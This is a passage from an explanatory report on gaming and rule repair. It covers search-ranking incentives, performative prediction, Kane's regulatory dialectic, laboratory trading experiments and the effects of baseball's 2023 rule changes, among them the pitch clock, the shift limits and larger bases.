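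A brief test of the coin toss on existing pages would show only its harm, because some people who searched for prices would get a worse page than before. The benefit comes later, when publishers change what they write. But if the mixed page serves readers at most a third as well as a dedicated one, no ranking rule, including the coin toss, has a better worst case than relevance ranking.

Randomness can also help when publishers differ in skill. Suppose one publisher can write a page worth 10 on prices or one worth 9 on repairs, and the other can write only a page worth 9.9 on prices. Under relevance ranking, the better writer writes about prices and nobody covers repairs. If the search engine instead chooses at random between pages of nearly equal quality, writing about prices is worth only 5 to the better writer, who switches to repairs. The total value to readers rises from 10 to 18.9.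 Ben Basat and colleagues prove that with two publishers, relevance ranking can end up with barely half of the best possible total, while such a random rule always achieves at least 59%.

These results assume that the search engine measures each page's relevance accurately, and that publishers gain only as much from a visit as readers do. The second assumption excludes much of search spam, where the publisher profits from a page that is useless to the reader.

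Publishers may also never settle on what to write. *The Search for Stability* (2023) models publishers who want to rank high but also to stay close to their original page. Suppose first place is worth $10 to a publisher, and completely rewriting a page to fit a search costs $6. If two publishers both do this, they share first place, so each gets $5 and loses $1 overall. Either would then do better by going back to its original page. Its rival could then stay first with only a slight rewrite, but the first publisher could beat that with a slightly bigger one, and the cycle would start again.

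### When repeated adjustments settle

The school that raised its pass mark to 54 worked out in advance how applicants would respond. Many rule-makers instead adjust after seeing the results. Suppose the school starts at 50, finds out each year which applicants were qualified, and then switches to the mark that would have worked best on that year's scores. In the first year, five applicants score exactly 50 and only one of them is qualified, so the school moves to 51. The next year, two of the five at the mark are qualified, so it moves to 52. Then three of the five are qualified, and a higher mark would have turned away more qualified applicants than unqualified ones. The school stays at 52 and admits two unqualified applicants every year, although a mark of 54 would admit none.

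Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a rule stable if it is the best one for the data that it itself produces. The mark of 52 is stable in this sense, and they show more generally that a stable rule need not be the best one available. They also prove that repeated adjustment must settle if errors are costed in a suitably smooth way (which a strict pass mark does not satisfy) and

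*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the most the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. *γ* measures how sharply the penalty for error curves upwards around the best rule, and *β* limits how fast the slope of that penalty can change as the rule or the data change.

In simple cases the condition means that actors must respond to a change in the rule by less than the change itself. Suppose a school sets its pass mark each year at the previous year's average score, and each extra point on the mark leads applicants to prepare enough to raise the average by half a point. An initial rise of 4 points then leads to rises of 2, 1 and so on, and the mark settles 8 points higher. If each extra point raised the average by 1.2 points, every rise would be bigger than the last.

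Repeated adjustment can also cycle without settling when actors respond abruptly. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, inspectors forecast what share of firms will use a banned tactic. If they forecast half or more, they inspect, and no firm uses it. Otherwise they don't inspect, and every firm uses it. If they base each forecast on the latest result, their forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%, and each is off by 100 percentage points. A fixed forecast of 50% would be off by only 50 points.

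Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants could alter three of ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines. They used real records of about 18,000 people but programmed how those people responded. Repeated adjustment of the lending rule settled within a few rounds when applicants found it hard to change their characteristics, but not when they found it easy. A method that moved the rule only a little each time also settled in some runs, although none of them met the condition under which the paper guarantees settling. So the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) is right that settling is not guaranteed when the assumptions fail, but it can still happen.

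The theory's assumption that the same rule always produces the same response is harder to relax. Under this assumption, a school that went back to a pass mark of 50 would see exactly the same gaming as the first time. The model would no longer hold if actors had learned a new trick in the meantime.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2013), the banking economist Edward Kane describes a cycle he calls the regulatory dialectic. A regulator makes a rule, firms find a way around it, the regulator writes a new rule, and the firms start again. In his view, the cycle has no lasting equilibrium. Nobody can know all the possible moves in advance, and firms get around a rule quickly, while new rules usually take a long time.

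The American government, for example, insures bank deposits only up to a limit. A private network called CDARS got around the limit by splitting a large deposit among many banks, so that each part stayed below it and a single customer could have as much as $50 million insured. Over 3,000 institutions had joined by the time Kane wrote. He thinks regulators are reluctant to undo an innovation once many people use it, so if they are slow to respond, they may never do so.

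Sometimes a new rule creates a new way to game the system. In the early 1970s, American regulators removed the ceilings on interest rates for large bank deposits. Kane explains in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that this encouraged money market funds to pool many small customers' savings into large deposits.

The formal models leave out this kind of invention. In the admissions example, applicants can buy coaching, but they can't invent a new way to pass. Kane's account includes such surprises, but it doesn't predict how long a repair will last or whether each round will leave users better off. Each round could do so even if the cycle never ends.

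The broadest form of the account is almost impossible to disprove. Kane writes that shadowy banking, his name for ways of exploiting government guarantees, "can never be eliminated". Even if nobody got around a rule for twenty years, he could still say that someone eventually would.

Some of Kane's narrower claims can be tested. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he proposes that bank managers adapt faster than regulators, so rapid change overwhelms the rules. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates of rules, workarounds and regulators' responses. He also argues that a rule keeping firms out of a market succeeds only if getting around it costs more than it earns. A rule that held for years even though avoiding it would have been profitable would count against him. Researchers would have to measure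 the cost of avoidance directly, because inferring a high cost from the absence of avoidance would make the argument circular.

Applicants make the same comparison when they decide whether to buy coaching, and Kane adds that technology tends to lower the cost. If a point of coaching cost 1 instead of 2, applicants would buy up to nine points and the school would need a pass mark of 59. Qualified applicants would then spend 45 in total, up from 20. Language models have made it cheaper to rewrite web pages, and Kurland and Tennenholtz warned in 2022 that publishers without such tools would lose their places in the rankings.

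### What to expect from a repair

These models suggest that actors will cluster at any limit a rule-maker sets. With a pass mark of 54, five applicants score exactly 54. After baseball banned the infield shift, fielders should stand as close to the forbidden side of second base as the rule allows. That alone wouldn't mean the ban had failed, since the pass mark of 54 still selects the right applicants.

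A repair should last longer if getting around it means giving up what the actor wanted. Spammers lose very little if they have to reword a message, but removing the link to their malware would defeat the purpose of sending it.

Draft lotteries, which partly randomize the order in which teams choose new players, should reduce tanking only if they make each extra loss less valuable. In the admissions example, the coaching stopped because the odds of admission rose slowly with the score. If a team's odds of an early pick still improved steeply with every loss, much of the temptation to lose would remain.

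A few small adjustments should be enough if actors respond only mildly. But if a small change makes many of them switch tactics at once, a rule-maker that always targets the latest tactic may do worse than one that keeps checking for several.

If Kane is right about speed, workarounds should appear soon after a repair, and the rule-maker should take longer to respond. Australian football may be a counterexample, since the league restricted deliberately conceding behinds the year after Hawthorn relied on the tactic in the 2008 final. Some defenders may have used it much earlier, though, which would fit Kane better. A sports league can also change its rules between seasons, and banking regulators rarely move that fast.

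## Trials before adoption: laboratory markets and minor leagues

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, and an exchange that introduces a speed bump may change its fees at the same time, as the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha did. That makes it hard to tell from real markets whether a speed bump reduces spending on speed. In a laboratory, economists can change one rule at a time and see everything the traders buy.

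### Speed bumps in the laboratory

Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican ran the experiment in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* with 56 management students in Toronto, mostly in groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, a computer acting as market maker mistakenly offered an asset worth 100 coins for free. The first student to reach the offer got the asset, unless the computer withdrew the offer first. Before the race, each student received 10 or 20 coins to keep or spend on speed. On average, an order took 5 seconds to arrive if the student spent nothing and 0.5 to 2 seconds, depending on the group, if the student spent everything.

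Some rounds had no speed bump. In the others, students' orders waited an extra one, three or five seconds on average. A symmetric bump also delayed the computer's withdrawal. The delay was either fixed or random, and a random delay could hold up one student longer than another. The table shows the share of their coins that students spent on speed.

| | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
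| No speed bump | 75% | – |
| Symmetric | 75% | 71% |
| Asymmetric | 60% | 59% |

Only the asymmetric bumps reduced spending by a statistically significant amount, and longer ones reduced it further, by about 8% for every two seconds. Khapko and Zoican had expected random symmetric delays to increase spending, because a fast student gains most when a rival is delayed, but they found no sign of this.

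Spending stayed high partly because the bump let many orders through. The computer took 5 seconds on average to withdraw its offer, but the time varied so much that the offer was still open after 5 seconds in 37% of cases. The students then raced one another for it. The experiment therefore doesn't test Baldauf and Mollner's argument that a bump would end the race if it stopped every sniper. It doesn't test Aoyagi's either, because in his model a bump encourages spending by narrowing the spread, and here the computer's price was always zero.

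The students also seem to have overspent. In a group of three with the middle-priced technology, 20 coins each and a fixed five-second asymmetric bump, spending all 20 coins raised a student's chance of winning by at most 12 percentage points, which was worth 12 coins. Yet the study's estimates imply that groups with this technology spent roughly 60% of their coins under the longest bump, and that share was similar whether students had 10 or 20 coins. The researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen round, at half a Canadian dollar per coin, so wasting 20 coins cost a student only about 30 cents on average. A trading firm with millions at stake might cut its spending by much more than 20%.

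### Batch auctions in the laboratory

Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, built a working version of the market in Budish, Cramton and Shim's model. They ran 24 markets of six people each, half with continuous trading and half with a batch auction every three seconds. Each market ran for eight four-minute periods, and traders could switch at any time between acting as a market maker, acting as a sniper and staying out. Software sent the orders, so quick reflexes didn't help. Traders could pay a fee to cut the delay on their messages from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds.

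The researchers tried one calm setting and two volatile ones, in which the asset's value jumped four times as often. The table gives the range of averages across the three settings, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traders buying speed | 56–69% (100%) | 20–32% (0%) |
| Traders acting as snipers | 31–58% (83%) | 14–21% (0%) |
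| Spread | 0.23–0.71 (0.32–0.57) | 0.10–0.18 (0) |

Batch auctions did better on every measure, and their spreads were close to 0.10, the lowest the software allowed. Under continuous trading, 2.6% of investors' orders went unfilled, sometimes because everyone was trying to snipe and nobody was posting prices. In the batch auctions, only 0.14% went unfilled.

The model predicted that nobody would buy speed in a batch auction, but this holds only if speed costs more than a lone fast sniper could earn. Speed cost less than that in the setting where batch traders bought the most of it. The value jumped once a second, by about 0.4 on average, and 13% of jumps came too late in the three-second interval for anyone but a fast trader to react. A lone fast sniper could therefore make roughly 0.05 per second, for a fee of about 0.01. If the advantage were a tenth of a millisecond, as in the earlier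 example, speed would matter for only one jump in a thousand. So the experiment may understate how far auctions would discourage spending on speed.

The experiment is less useful for judging the objections to auctions. Trading firms had complained that they would have to wait for the next auction to hedge. The experiment did not test this, because the software closed out every trade immediately at the asset's true value. There was also only one exchange, and everyone learned the asset's value from the same public signal. Aldrich and López Vargas acknowledge that their results matter for real markets only as far as the model describes those markets.

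### Contests to rank first

Raifer and colleagues ran contests in which people repeatedly edited documents to rank first for a search. Kurland and Tennenholtz described people copying winners. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same behavior in contests between people and language models, and among language models alone.

Language models also compete well. *RLRF* (2025) cites work by Bardas and colleagues in which models that had seen only a few examples did about as well as human publishers in a single round. *RLRF* used feedback from the ranking system to train models for longer contests, and they beat models without this training. A contest with inexperienced authors may therefore underestimate how well publishers will game a ranking after practising on it.

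These findings concern how authors respond to a ranking. To judge a repair, a search company also needs to know how those responses change when the ranking rule changes. It could find out by running the same contest under two rules, such as relevance ranking and Ben Basat and colleagues' coin toss, and comparing what the authors write after many rounds. Simulators such as *CSP* (2025), which uses language models as the authors, should make this fairly cheap. The results might not carry over to human authors, however. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* reports that ranking systems built on language models favour text that language models wrote.

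### The pitch clock

Major League Baseball (MLB) can test rules in the minor leagues, where its clubs develop young players. The main levels, from lowest to highest, are Low-A, High-A, Double-A and Triple-A. MLB has also tested rules in the Atlantic League, an independent partner. These trials use professional players in real games, but MLB usually applies a rule to a whole league, so the comparisons are weaker than in a laboratory.

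Double-A and Triple-A began testing the pitch clock, which limits the time between pitches, in 2015. The average game was 11 minutes shorter that year, according to Baseball America's *What the Minor League Data Says About New MLB Rules Changes*. But pitchers could reset the clock by stepping off the mound or throwing to a base. This workaround gradually undid the reduction, and by 2021 the average nine-inning Triple-A game took 3 hours and 4 minutes.

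Baseball America's *Did Pitch Clocks, Robo Umps And Other 2021 MiLB Rules Changes Work?* describes a stricter version tried in 2021 by a Low-A league in the western United States. The season began with a limit of two pickoff attempts (throws meant to catch a runner off base) per batter. With only this limit, games averaged 3 hours 2 minutes, one minute less than in 2019. On June 8 the league added a 15-second clock and counted stepping off as a pickoff attempt. Games then averaged 2 hours 41 minutes. The limit closed the loophole that had ruined the earlier clock.

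Scoring also rose after June 8, from 5.13 runs to 5.86. Warmer weather could explain the increase as easily as the clock could, and a comparison from the next April suggests the clock wasn't the cause. Axios' *MLB pitch clocks could come next season* (2022) compared 132 minor-league games with the clock with 335 without it. The games with the clock were 20 minutes shorter, but scoring was almost the same, at 5.11 and 5.13 runs.

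All four levels used the stricter clock in 2022, and CBS Sports' *Pitch clock cuts 25 minutes off minor-league baseball games in 2022* reports that the average game time fell from 3:03 to 2:38. Games in the Rookie leagues, which had no clock, became a minute longer. Baseball America's *Pitch Clocks Shortened Minor League Games By 26 Minutes In 2022* reports that games became only three minutes shorter in the western league that had adopted its clock the year before. Both results would be expected if the clock caused the drop elsewhere.

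This time the players adapted by speeding up. Fox News reported that pitchers broke the time limit 1.73 times per game in the second week and 0.41 times in week 24. The major league adopted a slightly more generous clock in 2023. Its games became shorter by almost exactly the amount predicted from the trial, 24 minutes according to West Hawaii Today's *MLB game time drops 24 minutes to 2:40 with pitch clock* (2023).

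### Shift limits and stolen bases

The trials of shift limits were a poorer guide. In the first half of the 2021 season, Double-A infielders had to stand on the infield dirt. In the second half, two also had to stand on each side of second base. That year, 307 of every 1,000 balls in play became hits, compared with 305 in 2019 and 309 in 2018.

In 2022 MLB extended the limits to High-A and Low-A but not to Triple-A. Hits per 1,000 balls in play fell by 7 in High-A and 6 in Low-A, and rose by 1 in Triple-A. By a difference-in-differences calculation, the limits reduced hits by 7 or 8 per 1,000, although they were meant to increase them. It is more likely that the levels were drifting apart for other reasons, since the rate in Double-A rose by 3 that year even though it had limits in both seasons.

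This evidence gave MLB little reason to expect more hits, but left-handed hitters did benefit when the major league restricted the shift in 2023, West Hawaii Today reported. Morgan Sword, MLB's executive in charge of baseball operations, had suggested a reason in 2021: minor-league teams shifted less. If so, the trial removed a tactic that many teams hardly used.

MLB also tested larger bases, which shorten the distance a runner must cover. Each of the two Triple-A leagues used them for half of the 2021 season. Runners succeeded in 76% of their steal attempts that year, up from 69–72% in 2015–19, and Sword counted the change as a modest success. But runners did no better with the larger bases than with the small ones that season. In one league they succeeded 75% of the time with either size, and in the other 77% of the time with small bases and 76% with large ones.

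The limit on pickoff attempts had a clearer effect than the larger bases. In Low-A, attempted steals rose from 2.4 to 3.2 per game and the success rate rose from 68% to 77%. The major leagues introduced both changes in 2023 and had their most stolen bases since 1987. The trials suggest that the pickoff limit contributed more to the increase than the larger bases did.

### Cameras and the strike zone

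If a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone. Catchers try to receive borderline pitches so that they look like strikes, a skill known as framing. A camera system that called every pitch would make framing worthless.

In 2021, MLB tested cameras for calling balls and strikes in a Low-A league, using the strike zone in the rulebook. Young pitchers often missed the zone. Human umpires would normally have stretched it to keep the game moving, but the cameras applied it exactly, so there were more walks and games became longer. In July the league made the zone shorter and wider, and walks fell from 12.9% of plate appearances to 11.4%. The trial showed that umpires had not been enforcing the written rule, and that enforcing it exactly made the game worse.

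The major league chose a milder system for 2026. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, catcher or pitcher can challenge a call and have the cameras check it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. MLB (2025) said that players strongly preferred this to having cameras make every call. The challenge system also preserves most of the value of framing, because players challenge few calls. In Triple-A in 2025, they challenged only 3% of the calls they could have, according to *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026).

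The table compares success rates in two trials with those in the first major-league season. The major-league rates come from the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The Triple-A figure for catchers includes some challenges by pitchers.

| Challenges that succeeded | Spring training 2025 | Triple-A 2025 | Major league 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
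| All | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| By batters | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| By catchers | 56% | 55% | 59% |

Challenges per game were also close to the forecast, at 4.35 compared with 4.1 in spring training. These figures measure how often players challenge and how well they choose, not whether the system improves the game. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, thinks it has made batters more selective and forced pitchers to throw more strikes. That is one manager's impression, but if he is right, it is a bigger change than any of the overturned calls, and the success rates in the trials did not show it.

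### Stakes, time and workarounds

Players behave differently when a game matters more. In spring training they used challenges fairly evenly through the game, because the veterans tended to play only the early innings. During the Triple-A season, batters challenged 3.5% of eligible calls in the first inning and 8% in the ninth. In the first major-league playoffs with the system, teams challenged more often than in the regular season and batters won more of their challenges, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

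A short trial can also end before actors find a workaround. If MLB had judged the 2015 clock on its first season, it would have seen a saving of 11 minutes and might have adopted a rule with a large loophole in the major leagues. Aldrich and López Vargas's laboratory markets ran for about half an hour. Traders in the batch auctions changed roles less often after the first two periods, which suggests they had settled down, but they could choose only from the options on the screen.

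Running such an experiment for longer would not solve this, because its participants could only make markets, snipe or stay out. They couldn't split up an order, move to another exchange or try something the researchers hadn't thought of. Minor-league pitchers were free to invent, and they found the way to reset the clock. But their clubs care more about developing players than about winning minor-league games, so they may not look for subtler tricks. A rule-maker could make up for this by paying participants to defeat a draft rule. In web search, the training method in *RLRF* could similarly let language models practise against a proposed ranking before real publishers see it.

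## Baseball's 2023 rules: before-and-after studies

In 2023, MLB introduced a pitch clock, a limit on pickoff attempts, larger bases and a restriction on the infield shift. MLB could then see what major-league teams did when their own seasons depended on the new rules, which minor-league trials couldn't show. All four rules took effect at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Shifts, strikeouts and longer games

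By 2022, left-handed batters were hitting more balls into a shift than into a normal arrangement of fielders, according to FanGraphs' *How Have the New Rules Changed the Game?* (2023). Teams at first used the shift only against batters who pulled the ball a lot, which for a left-hander means hitting it to the right side. Defector recounts that teams then shifted against batters who pulled the ball less and less often, because almost everyone pulled it enough to make the shift worthwhile.

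A few hits to the empty side wouldn't have stopped teams from using the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra fielder on the right turns 10 of every 100 pulled ground balls from hits into outs, and the gap on the left turns 20 of every 100 other ground balls from outs into hits. A batter who pulls 80 of his 100 ground balls loses 8 hits to the shift and gains 4. The other team would have a reason to stop shifting only if he pulled fewer than 67.

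Games had also become longer. The average nine-inning game took 2 hours 33 minutes in 1981 and 3 hours 10 minutes in 2021. Over the same period, strikeouts rose from about 9 to about 17 per game, counting both teams, according to Polora's *How much shorter are baseball games since the pitch clock?* (2026). The two trends are connected because a strikeout takes more pitches than other outs, and David Smith, founder of the baseball database Retrosheet, found that the number of pitches is the biggest factor in a game's length. Teams' analysts aren't responsible for all of this. Players are bigger than they used to be and throw harder, while the pitcher still stands the same distance from the batter.

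### What the rules require

MLB (2022) said the changes would improve the pace of play, increase action and reduce injuries. Under the pitch clock, a pitcher must start his motion within 15 seconds if the bases are empty and within 20 if there is a runner. The batter must be ready with eight seconds left, and may call one timeout per turn at bat. The umpire calls a ball if the pitcher is late and a strike if the batter is late. Players have 30 seconds between batters (Fox Sports, *MLB rule changes*).

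The pitcher may step off the mound or throw to a base twice per plate appearance. If he does so a third time without getting a runner out, the runners advance. Without this limit, pitchers could have kept resetting the clock, as they did in the minor leagues after 2015.

MLB enlarged the bases from 15 to 18 inches square, which shortened the distance from first to second and from second to third by 4.5 inches. It gave safety as the main reason, citing a 13.5% fall in base-related injuries in the minor leagues, but also said it expected more steal attempts.

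The shift restriction requires two infielders on each side of second base when the pitcher releases the ball, and they can't switch sides. All four must also have their feet on the infield, which prevents teams from moving an infielder into the outfield, a tactic that had become almost six times as common since the start of 2018.

MLB wanted its limits on defensive shifts to produce a "more traditional aesthetic" and more balls in play. The second aim is puzzling because fielders' positions don't determine whether the batter hits the ball. The rule could increase balls in play only indirectly, for example if batters who make contact often became more valuable and played more.

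An 11-member committee of club representatives, players and an umpire approved the rules by majority vote. All the players on it opposed the clock and the shift restriction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MLB adopts pitch clock, shift limits, bigger bases for 2023* (2022).

### Game times and stolen bases through 2026

The table's game times come from AP's *Average time of 9-inning game up 2 minutes to 2:38*. Its stolen bases per game are the season totals in AP's *Flamethrowers rule mound* divided by the 2,430 games in a season. The 2026 game time comes from Sports Illustrated's *MLB Games Are Taking Longer Again* and covers the first 421 games. The 2026 stolen-base figure comes from StatMuse and covers games through about mid-June.

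| Season | Average nine-inning game | Stolen bases per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 3:10 | – |
| 2022 | 3:04 | 1.02 |
| 2023 | 2:40 | 1.44 |
| 2024 | 2:36 | 1.49 |
| 2025 | 2:38 | 1.42 |
| 2026 (part) | 2:43 | 1.37 |

Games had already become six minutes shorter in 2022, the year before the pitch clock arrived. AP's *MLB average game time drops 6 minutes ahead of pitch clock* attributes this to PitchCom, a device that lets catchers send their signals electronically. Anyone who compared 2023 with 2021 would therefore credit the clock with saving 30 minutes instead of 24.

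There is no unaffected group of major-league games for comparison, but the details of play are convincing evidence that the pitch clock shortened games. FanGraphs found early in the 2023 season that batters per game and pitches per batter had hardly changed. Pitchers were taking 3 seconds less per pitch with the bases empty and 4.5 seconds less with a runner on. At about 295 pitches per game, that saves between 15 and 22 minutes, and the limit on time between batters could account for much of the rest of the reduction. Every team's games became shorter, by 18 to 30 minutes. The number of nine-inning games lasting three and a half hours or more fell from 391 in 2021 to three in 2025.

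The evidence is less clear about which rule produced the extra stolen bases. Catchers' throws to second base took 1.97 seconds in early 2023 and 1.98 the year before, so FanGraphs concluded that runners were succeeding because they started farther from first base. That finding and the minor-league trials both point to the pickoff limit. The larger bases shortened the 90-foot distance from first to second by only 4.5 inches. Teams scored about 0.3 more runs per game than in 2022, but the extra steals accounted for only about a tenth of that increase.

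Defences may since have become better at preventing stolen bases. Runners succeeded in 79.6% of their steal attempts in early 2023, which would have been a record for a full season. By mid-June 2026 they were trying about as often, 1.8 times per game, but succeeding only 76% of the time. *Tom Verducci's 10 Big Takeaways That Define the 2026 MLB Season* (2026) nevertheless describes singles, bunts and stolen bases as the foundation of the best teams in each league.

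### How much left-handed batters gained

The shift restriction is the only 2023 rule with a natural comparison group in the major leagues, because teams had shifted far more against left-handed batters than against right-handed ones. Kennedy-Shaffer used this contrast in a difference-in-differences study, which covers only plate appearances with the bases empty, when teams shifted most.

The study has two main measures. Batting average on balls in play is the share of balls hit into the field of play that become hits. On-base percentage is the share of plate appearances in which the batter reaches base, including by a walk.

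| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balls in play, left-handed | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.012 |
| Balls in play, right-handed | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.003 |
| On-base, left-handed | 0.299 | 0.315 | 0.015 |
| On-base, right-handed | 0.303 | 0.309 | 0.006 |

(The 0.015 differs from the subtraction of the two printed figures because of rounding.)

Subtracting right-handers' gains from left-handers' gives an estimated effect of 0.012 − 0.003 = 0.009 on balls in play and 0.015 − 0.006 = 0.009 for on-base percentage. In baseball a thousandth is called a point, so the estimate is nine points on each measure. Comparing only left-handers before and after would have given 12 and 15 points. The subtraction also removes the effect of the pitch clock, if the clock affected left- and right-handed batters equally. If the restriction helped some right-handers too, nine points is an underestimate.

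By the same method, left-handers' walk rate rose by 0.5 percentage points, which accounts for about five of the nine points in the on-base figure. Where fielders stand doesn't directly affect walks. Pitchers may have become more careful with left-handers once they had lost the shift, but walks could also have risen for some unrelated reason. The gain on balls in play is therefore better evidence of the restriction's direct effect.

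Either way, the overall effect on the game is small. Left-handers batting with the bases empty made up 23.3% of plate appearances in 2023, so a nine-point gain for them is a gain of about two points for the league, if the rule changed nothing else. That is one extra runner in every 500 plate appearances, or one every six or seven games.

Kennedy-Shaffer also ran the calculation for earlier pairs of seasons. The results centred on zero, as they should, but those for 2021 and 2022 were both negative, so left-handers were already falling behind. Kennedy-Shaffer suggests this was because teams were shifting more often and more effectively. If so, left-handers would have fallen further behind in 2023 without the ban, and the estimate of nine points is too low. If they would have lost another three points, for example, the true effect would be 12.

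The nine-point estimate could instead be too high. If left-handers were unlucky in 2022, they would have recovered somewhat in 2023 under any rules. The gain lasted through 2024, which makes a lucky 2023 less likely but doesn't rule out an unlucky 2022. Left-handers had lost ground two years in a row, so I think a real decline is more likely than bad luck.

### Estimates for individual batters

Kennedy-Shaffer also studied 30 batters who had faced the shift in at least 75% of their bases-empty plate appearances in 2022. No single player is a perfect match for any of them, so the study compared each with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of batters who had rarely faced the shift, with weights chosen to make it resemble the batter's record before 2023. The estimated effect is the gap between the batter and his synthetic control in 2023.

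Before the 2023 rules, Corey Seager of the Texas Rangers had faced the shift 92.8% of the time. His on-base percentage was compared with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other players that estimates what his figure would have been without the rule change. The control was 63% Starling Marte and 37% Carlos Correa. In 2023 its on-base percentage was 0.305 and Seager's was 0.390, an estimated gain of 85 points.

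The rule probably doesn't account for all of that. Before the season, David Kagan estimated in The Dispatch that Seager could gain up to 20 hits without the shift. Over 650 plate appearances, 20 hits are worth about 31 points. The rule's estimated effect on Seager in 2024 was close to zero, which also suggests that he simply had an excellent 2023.

The study ran the same calculation on each of the 58 batters who had rarely faced the shift, to see how large a gap chance could produce. About half of these placebo estimates were positive, as expected if nothing had changed for those batters. Among the 30 heavily shifted batters, about three quarters were positive. Seager, Shohei Ohtani and Matt Olson each had a bigger on-base estimate than all 58 placebo batters. A batter would exceed all 58 by chance about once in 59 times, so three out of 30 is more than luck would normally produce.

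Batters who had faced more shifts also tended to gain more, by about 11 points of on-base percentage for every 10 percentage points of shifting. But Joey Gallo, who had faced the shift 90% of the time, gained nothing. The estimates support the finding that heavily shifted batters gained as a group, but they are much less reliable for individual players.

### How teams adapted

As the theory predicts, shortstops now stand almost directly behind second base, as close to the other side as the rule allows. FanGraphs reports that left-handers' batting average on ground balls up the middle was 0.284 in 2008–14, before shifts became common, and 0.239 in 2015–22. In early 2023 it was 0.243, so the restriction had restored almost none of those hits.

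Left-handed batters did better elsewhere. Their average on all ground balls rose from 0.226 to 0.236, though it had been 0.241 in 2017, when shifts were legal. Their gains on line drives would add about 250 hits over a full season. FanGraphs judged that the restriction had accomplished little and suggested that MLB could keep fielders out of a wedge of ground behind second base. These figures are early, but they are consistent with the small gain Kennedy-Shaffer found. Fielders had made their main adjustment within weeks, which may explain why that gain didn't shrink in 2024.

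Players took longer to find ways to exploit the pitch clock. At first they concentrated on obeying it, and violations fell from 0.70 per game in early 2023 to 0.32 a year later, according to Fox Sports' *Average game time drops 1 minute to 2:36*. Since then, pitchers have let the clock run lower before they throw, partly to unsettle the batter, according to Sports Illustrated. Batters have called more timeouts every year, from 7.7 per game in early 2023 to 16.9 in early 2026. The rule allows one per plate appearance, or about 76 a game, so batters still use less than a quarter of their timeouts.

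These habits help explain why games in early 2026 were six minutes longer than a year earlier. Per game, the new ball-strike challenges added 63 seconds, and five extra pitches added perhaps two minutes. The other three minutes is only about 0.6 seconds per pitch.

Another tactic, calling pitches from the dugout, may slow games further. The Miami Marlins and Colorado Rockies have begun doing this, and it adds 3 minutes 41 seconds to a Rockies game. Both teams allowed far fewer runs in the first weeks of 2026 than a year earlier. A few weeks is too little evidence to credit the tactic, but other teams may copy it anyway.

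### Strikeouts and maximum effort

The rules did little to reduce strikeouts. Teams averaged 8.36 strikeouts per game in 2025, the lowest figure since 2017, and 8.33 in 2026 up to mid-June. The two teams in a game still combine for almost 17, about the same as in 2021. The league's batting average was 0.245 in 2025, not far above the record low of 0.237 from 1968.

Pitchers also kept throwing harder. AP reports that the average speed of a four-seam fastball, the standard fast pitch, rose from 91.9 miles per hour in 2008 to a record 94.5 in 2025. A study that MLB released in December 2024 concluded that higher speeds, an emphasis on maximum effort and attempts to make pitches move more had probably caused a large increase in pitchers' injuries.

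Pitchers' pursuit of speed looks like another degraded equilibrium, because a pitcher who throws more gently to protect his arm may lose his place to one who doesn't. Chris Young, who runs baseball operations for the Rangers, said that some players need more speed to reach the next level, but that the speed brings risk. None of the 2023 rules changed the reward for throwing hard. MLB has since restricted offseason scouting of amateurs to discourage them from training all year.

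### Was the shift a problem?

Kagan defended the shift as clever play and argued in 2023 that MLB was treating the wrong problem. He thought offence had declined because pitching had become so good, and that batters should adapt to the shift, for example by bunting towards the empty side. He also objected to the pitch clock. A tied spring-training game ended with the bases loaded when the batter was given a third strike for not looking at the pitcher with eight seconds left on the clock.

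The figures on strikeouts and fastballs support Kagan's diagnosis. His advice to wait for batters to catch up is weaker, since shifts had spread for about a decade and batters had not caught up.

Some fans enjoyed the shift. One reader commented on the FanGraphs article that the shift had produced surprise bunts by power hitters and unusual plays in the field, and that MLB had given these up for almost nothing. Another preferred to see second basemen run for the ball instead of waiting where it would land. Counting hits can't settle that disagreement. MLB said it wanted a more traditional look, and the restriction achieved that as soon as it took effect, whether or not it produced more runners.

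### Would another league get the same result?

Ricou looked at rule changes in 101 leagues across seven sports. Pitch clocks shortened games in all four baseball leagues tested, but by different amounts, and the prediction that each second on the clock would have the same effect in every league was wrong. Other rule changes also worked in the intended direction. For example, when basketball's world governing body moved the three-point line farther out, the share of shots taken from behind it fell by about a tenth.

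Leagues also tend to keep their own habits under a new rule. Football's top leagues stayed in nearly the same order when the substitution limit rose, and Ricou correctly predicted that twelve second-tier leagues would too, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In other sports, leagues kept their order in only four of eight tests, but the tests were too small for the four failures to count much against the pattern. Baseball's test had four leagues, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so only a perfect match was unlikely enough by chance to pass. If the true correlation had been 0.7 in every test, only about four of the eight would have passed.

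Ricou wrote down most of the tests before reading the data, but kept them in a private repository whose history was later rewritten, so outsiders can't fully check the dates. The tests also don't show why leagues differ.

Ricou advises rule-makers to compare each league with its own earlier seasons and to wait several seasons before judging a change. In most of the football leagues, only about three quarters of the eventual increase in substitutions came in the first year.

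## Rules that reward losing: draft lotteries and tournament formats

While baseball teams used the infield shift to win games, the NBA's rules have for decades given some teams a reason to lose.

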